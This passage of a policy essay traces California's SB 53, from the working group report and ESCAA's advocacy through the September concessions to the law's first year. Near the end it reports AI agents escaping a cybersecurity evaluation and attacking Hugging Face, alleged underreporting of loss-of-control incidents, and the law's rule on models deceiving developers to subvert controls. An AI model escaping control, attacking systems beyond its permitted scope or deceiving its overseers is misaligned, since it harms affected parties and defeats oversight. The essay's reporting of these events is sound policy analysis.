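The draft pleased people who had fought over SB 1047. Wiener told CalMatters that it struck "a thoughtful balance", and said his office was considering which recommendations to add to SB 53. Megan Stokes of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, praised its careful survey of existing laws. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, headlined its post *California posts surprisingly promising AI Working Group draft report*. Koji Flynn-Do of the Secure AI Project, which supports safety rules, thought the draft had "something for people on both sides".

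The draft endorsed no bill, and some readers wanted more from it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had supported SB 1047 and signed a public letter calling for whistleblower protections at AI companies, called the draft progress but wished it had made more specific proposals. Jonathan Mehta Stein, who chairs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, criticized it more harshly, saying that it mainly urged the state to wait and see, which could slow bills on harms that were already well documented. He warned that if California failed to act "because industry is uncomfortable with regulation", other states would set the terms.

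Stein was right that the draft gave legislators little guidance on which bills to pass, and the final report did not change that. "Wait and see" is a less fair description of the argument. Flynn-Do had noticed the draft's warning that the chance to regulate might soon pass, and the final version added several paragraphs of new evidence about risk. However, a legislator who wanted to delay could still quote the report's many remarks about uncertainty.

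The working group received over 60 submissions, with universities, businesses and non-profit organisations each contributing at least a quarter. Its feedback form promised not to attribute any comment to an individual, so the final report summarises the arguments without names. Some people thought computing thresholds were necessary and others wanted a firmer rejection of them, though everyone who discussed them acknowledged significant flaws. Others doubted that the state had enough technical expertise to regulate AI at all.

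Several organisations published their submissions. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), which works on civil liberties, commended the draft's "thoughtful exploration" of the issues, and Fathom (2025) found "a wealth of valuable insight" in it. The AI Alliance, in its *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*, asked the group to explain why the state needed new rules where existing laws might be enough. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025) wrote about liability and insurance, among other subjects, in *LawAI’s Comments on the Draft Report*. The Greenlining Institute (2025), which campaigns for communities of colour to build wealth, came closest to ESCAA's interest in economic justice.

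ESCAA is not known to have made a public submission or issued a statement responding to the draft or final report when they came out. The working group did not disclose who commented, so it is unclear whether ESCAA took part.

Several people stressed the need for public money for AI research, which ESCAA had long wanted, and mentioned researchers' poor access to computing power and New York's Empire AI. Bommasani and colleagues recorded these comments under topics outside the report's scope, which they had based on their reading of Newsom's request. The request was about guardrails for frontier models and, like the veto message, did not mention CalCompute, the public computing cluster. Anyone who wanted to revive CalCompute would have to make the case for it without the working group's help.

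## How the organisation used the report to argue for SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*, ten weeks before the working group published its draft report. The version the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in April protected AI companies' employees who warned of catastrophic dangers and revived the plan for CalCompute. ESCAA co-sponsored the bill, this time with Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and the Secure AI Project.

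The co-sponsors and their allies told the committee that AI researchers and engineers would probably be the first to know if a product threatened public safety, but that their contracts might stop them from speaking up. In discussing CalCompute, the committee quoted a Washington Post article reporting that Meta wanted to acquire 350,000 specialised chips, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68. The article also quoted a warning from Fei-Fei Li, one of the working group's leaders, that the public sector lagged well behind industry in resources and talent. Her warning supported the case for CalCompute, which the working group's report did not address.

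The committee received no opposition in time for its hearing, and the Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 on 28 May.

### The July amendments and the September concessions

Soon after the working group published its final report, the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws failed in Congress. On 9 July Wiener announced amendments that made SB 53 a safety bill as well, requiring the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations and to report serious incidents to the attorney general. Encode AI (2025) said the changes would "codify" the working group's recommendations. Nine months earlier, Teri Olle had doubted that anything meaningful would come of the group, but in Encode's release she said that including the protections "recommended by Gov. Newsom's AI commission" was a chance to be "on the right side of history".

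A week later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed to strengthen the bill, again citing the report. Its amendments required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. They also required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency, and to report imminent threats within 24 hours. The committee limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, to spare startups.

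Much of this did not last. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless Wiener amended it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes that he made in response in its analysis of the version of 5 September:

- The maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
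- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- The audits disappeared.
- The revenue threshold for the heavier duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The attorney general lost the power to update by regulation the definition of who is covered. The Department of Technology would instead make yearly recommendations to the legislature.
- Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from models they used internally. They would send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.
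- Several kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm.

The July version of the bill counted any theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. The final text counts a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury, so if a foreign government stole a company's weights, the company might not have to report it until someone used them to hurt people. One revision instead broadened the bill, lowering the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

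The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to the final version the next day by 29 votes to 8, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* records. The Senate's vote on SB 1047 had been almost the same. The unanimous vote in May had been on a version of SB 53 without the safety rules. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

### What ESCAA said about the bill

ESCAA issued three statements in the last month of the campaign, and only one of them mentions the working group.

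On 29 August, after the bill cleared the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the group paired it with AB 325, a bill against software that helps companies fix prices. In Economic Security California Action's *California Legislature Advances Bills to Democratize AI Access* (2025), Olle said that "Big Tech and corporate giants shouldn't have a stranglehold on AI" and that the two bills would restore economic competition. The release mentioned whistleblowers and transparency in a single sentence, and Olle's remarks did not address safety.

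Economic Security California Action first used the report to argue for SB 53 on 13 September, when the bill was about to reach Newsom. In the organisation's *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025), Olle said that the bill "implements the recommendations of Governor Newsom's AI Working Group". The release also borrowed the report's motto, describing the safety rules as "common sense 'trust, but verify' standards". But it discussed CalCompute before either of these, opening with access to computing power and naming Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the "tiny handful of corporate giants" that controlled it. Olle mentioned the working group in the fourth sentence of her statement, introducing it with "also", and then gave another paragraph to CalCompute.

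Economic Security California Action's statement of 29 September, *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025), again did not mention the working group. It covered the safety standards in half a sentence and used the rest of that sentence to praise "a public option for computing power". The national affiliate did mention the report that day. Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025) noted that the law "follows recommendations" from the group Newsom had set up after the veto, and predicted that CalCompute would "dilute this concentrated market".

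The most likely explanation for this pattern is that the report was useful mainly for persuading Newsom. He had commissioned it and cited it in June as proof of California's leadership, so rejecting a bill that its backers described as his own experts' advice would have been awkward. ESCAA did not need the report to explain why it wanted the bill, because its reasons were much the same as in February 2024, when it presented SB 1047 mainly as a way to widen access to computing.

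In these statements, Olle cited the report's authority but did not praise its reasoning or withdraw her criticism of the working group's leadership. The statements are not evidence that she had changed her mind about the group, since an advocate can cite a report's authority while remaining sceptical of how the governor chose its authors.

### Whether the law implements the recommendations

Bommasani and colleagues did not endorse any bill, as Senator Scott Wiener's office acknowledged in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. Saying that SB 53 "implements the recommendations" is therefore a stronger claim than it looks. The California Legislature was more careful, stating only that the working group had "recommended sound principles" in the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

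| The report's advice | The final law | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose safety practices, testing before release, data sources and how people use models | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their risk assessments at each release. Nothing on data sources or patterns of use | Good on safety, absent on the rest |
| Make incident reports compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, starting with a narrow list | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. The public may also report | Close, but the list mostly excludes near misses |
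| Consider protecting a wider range of whistleblowers' disclosures, and perhaps contractors | Protects employees responsible for critical safety risks who report a serious danger or a breach of the law. No contractors | Partial |
| Encourage independent testing and give researchers a safe harbour | Developers describe their approach to outside evaluation and the extent to which they used it. No compulsory audit or safe harbour | Weak |
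| Use computation at most as a first filter, and keep thresholds up to date | More than 10^26 operations, then revenue above $500 million. Yearly review, but only the legislature can change the figures | Mixed |

The framework requirement is the best support for Olle's claim. The report had noted a gap in protection for employees who expose a breach of company policy. SB 53 addresses this gap by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A serious departure from a framework can now be a violation of the law, which a covered employee can report.

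However, SB 53 covers too few employees. CalMatters describes them as people whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety may fall outside that definition, although the co-sponsors had included such engineers among the people who would learn of a danger first.

The claim that SB 53 implemented the report's recommendations is hard to defend when it comes to outside evaluation. In July, the Assembly committee had justified the 2030 audits as a way to implement the working group's advice on third-party assessment. Wiener had told the committee that the attorney general's power to adjust the bill's scope was "recommended by the Report". Both provisions were gone by 5 September. Olle made the claim eight days later without mentioning that the bill's supporters had just given them up. It would have been accurate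 to say that the bill drew on some of the recommendations, and the text of ESCAA's release, unlike Olle's statement, used the phrase "drawing on".

SB 53's thresholds match the report more in form than in substance. The law has two tiers of requirements, which SB 1047 lacked. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a basic transparency report, report critical incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only those with over $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The count of operations includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

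But the second stage depends on the developer's size, a kind of threshold that the working group had generally advised against. SB 53 does use the tests of models' abilities that the group found more promising, though at a later point, and it lets each large developer define the capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers must explain their definitions, but no state body checks whether they are sensible. The revenue threshold is easier to defend as a way to protect startups than as a measure of danger. The legislature conceded this when it found that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that this might require another law.

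CalCompute did not come from the report. It was in the bill before the July amendments, and Wiener's office did not list it as something SB 53 had drawn from the working group. ESCAA never claimed that it did, but by praising CalCompute and the report's recommendations in one statement, it lent CalCompute a little of the recommendations' authority.

### What was lost since SB 1047

SB 53 has no equivalent of the most demanding parts of the vetoed bill. It does not forbid the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk, require a way to shut a model down, or set up a board to oversee developers. The final list of what developers must publish omits the July requirement to disclose whether a shutdown was possible. The law also omits the annual audits, and Wiener's office stressed that it creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause.

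SB 53's penalties are also much smaller. The maximum is $1 million per violation, about a tenth of SB 1047's limit for a first violation involving the cheapest models it covered. That is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to be required to have a safety framework. Fines for repeated violations could add up, but a single fine would matter little to a leading developer.

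SB 53 kept SB 1047's requirements for published safety plans and incident reports, its plan for CalCompute, and protection for some whistleblowers. It also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Wiener's office called this requirement a world first.

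SB 53 is a much weaker law than SB 1047 would have been. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that it amounts to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. This description is only slightly unfair. Companies must publish and obey their plans, so the plans are no longer voluntary in the sense that Olle had complained about after the veto, but each company still decides how demanding to make its own.

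SB 53 was arguably a gain because California had no binding rule on catastrophic risk after the veto. The report probably helped to change that. Wiener added the transparency rules three weeks after it was published and cited it to defend them. The California Governor's Office says in *California becomes the first state to launch a tool* (2026) that the report's recommendations "helped lead to" Newsom's signature, and that other states have since modelled laws on SB 53.

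The report's contribution is harder to judge because the duties also became much lighter. Despite the objections in his veto message, Newsom signed a law that uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047, applies regardless of the setting in which people use a model, and leaves out small specialised models. Perhaps the working group persuaded him that computation was an acceptable first filter. But the simpler explanation is that he could accept an imperfect threshold once it triggered much lighter duties. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) presented the law as a way to build public trust while continuing to spur innovation. Anthropic's support and the concessions to the bill's opponents must have made that claim easier to make.

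### The law in its first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center now hosts a portal for incident reports and confidential summaries of internal risks. In February the Midas Project made the first public accusation of a violation, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It argued that OpenAI should have sought clarification first if it found the rules unclear. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI.

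A more serious test came in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules, but does not mention SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it. In Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

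About 700 agents took part in the attack over two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, but nobody reported a death or an injury. Under the final law, a loss of control that injures no one is a critical safety incident only if it causes catastrophic harm or meets the narrow test for deception. The July version, written before the September concessions, also counted damage to property rights and would have been more likely to cover the attack. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. SB 53's rules on internal use would not necessarily have made the others public, because the summaries they require are confidential.

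SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the law's thresholds. The governor's budget requested one permanent manager and $360,000 for temporary staff and consultants to do this and related work. In the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026), published in April, legislative staff recommended approving the request.

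The same agenda contains no item for CalCompute. ESCAA and its national affiliate had celebrated the creation of a public option, but SB 53, like SB 1047, provided only for a 14-member consortium to design one, and even that depends on funding from the legislature. By May 2026 the state had not appointed the consortium, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project and was collecting nominations for the seats. The consortium's report, also due by 1 January 2027, must cover the cost of a cluster, possible sources of funding and who would be allowed to use it. In August the state's official listing, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, showed the deadline but no filed report. Another outside group had meanwhile sought private money on the fundraising site Manifund to write the framework itself and deliver it to the state, though even a good plan from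 volunteers would not provide the public money to build a cluster.

By then Olle had turned to other bills on market power. In April 2026 OpenAI published proposals for sharing the gains from AI, including a public wealth fund and a "right to AI". Some resembled the Economic Security Project's ideas. Olle told POLITICO's *Who Will Benefit From the AI Boom?* (2026) that "we have not so far seen OpenAI do the kinds of things" it was suggesting, or contribute to such policies. Chris Lehane, the company's global affairs chief, had not named any legislation it might support. ESCAA was sponsoring another Wiener bill, the BASED Act, to stop companies from favouring their own products on their sites. Olle defended the bill by saying that the dominant companies' "stranglehold" on the market was stifling startups, the same word she had used for SB 53 the previous August.
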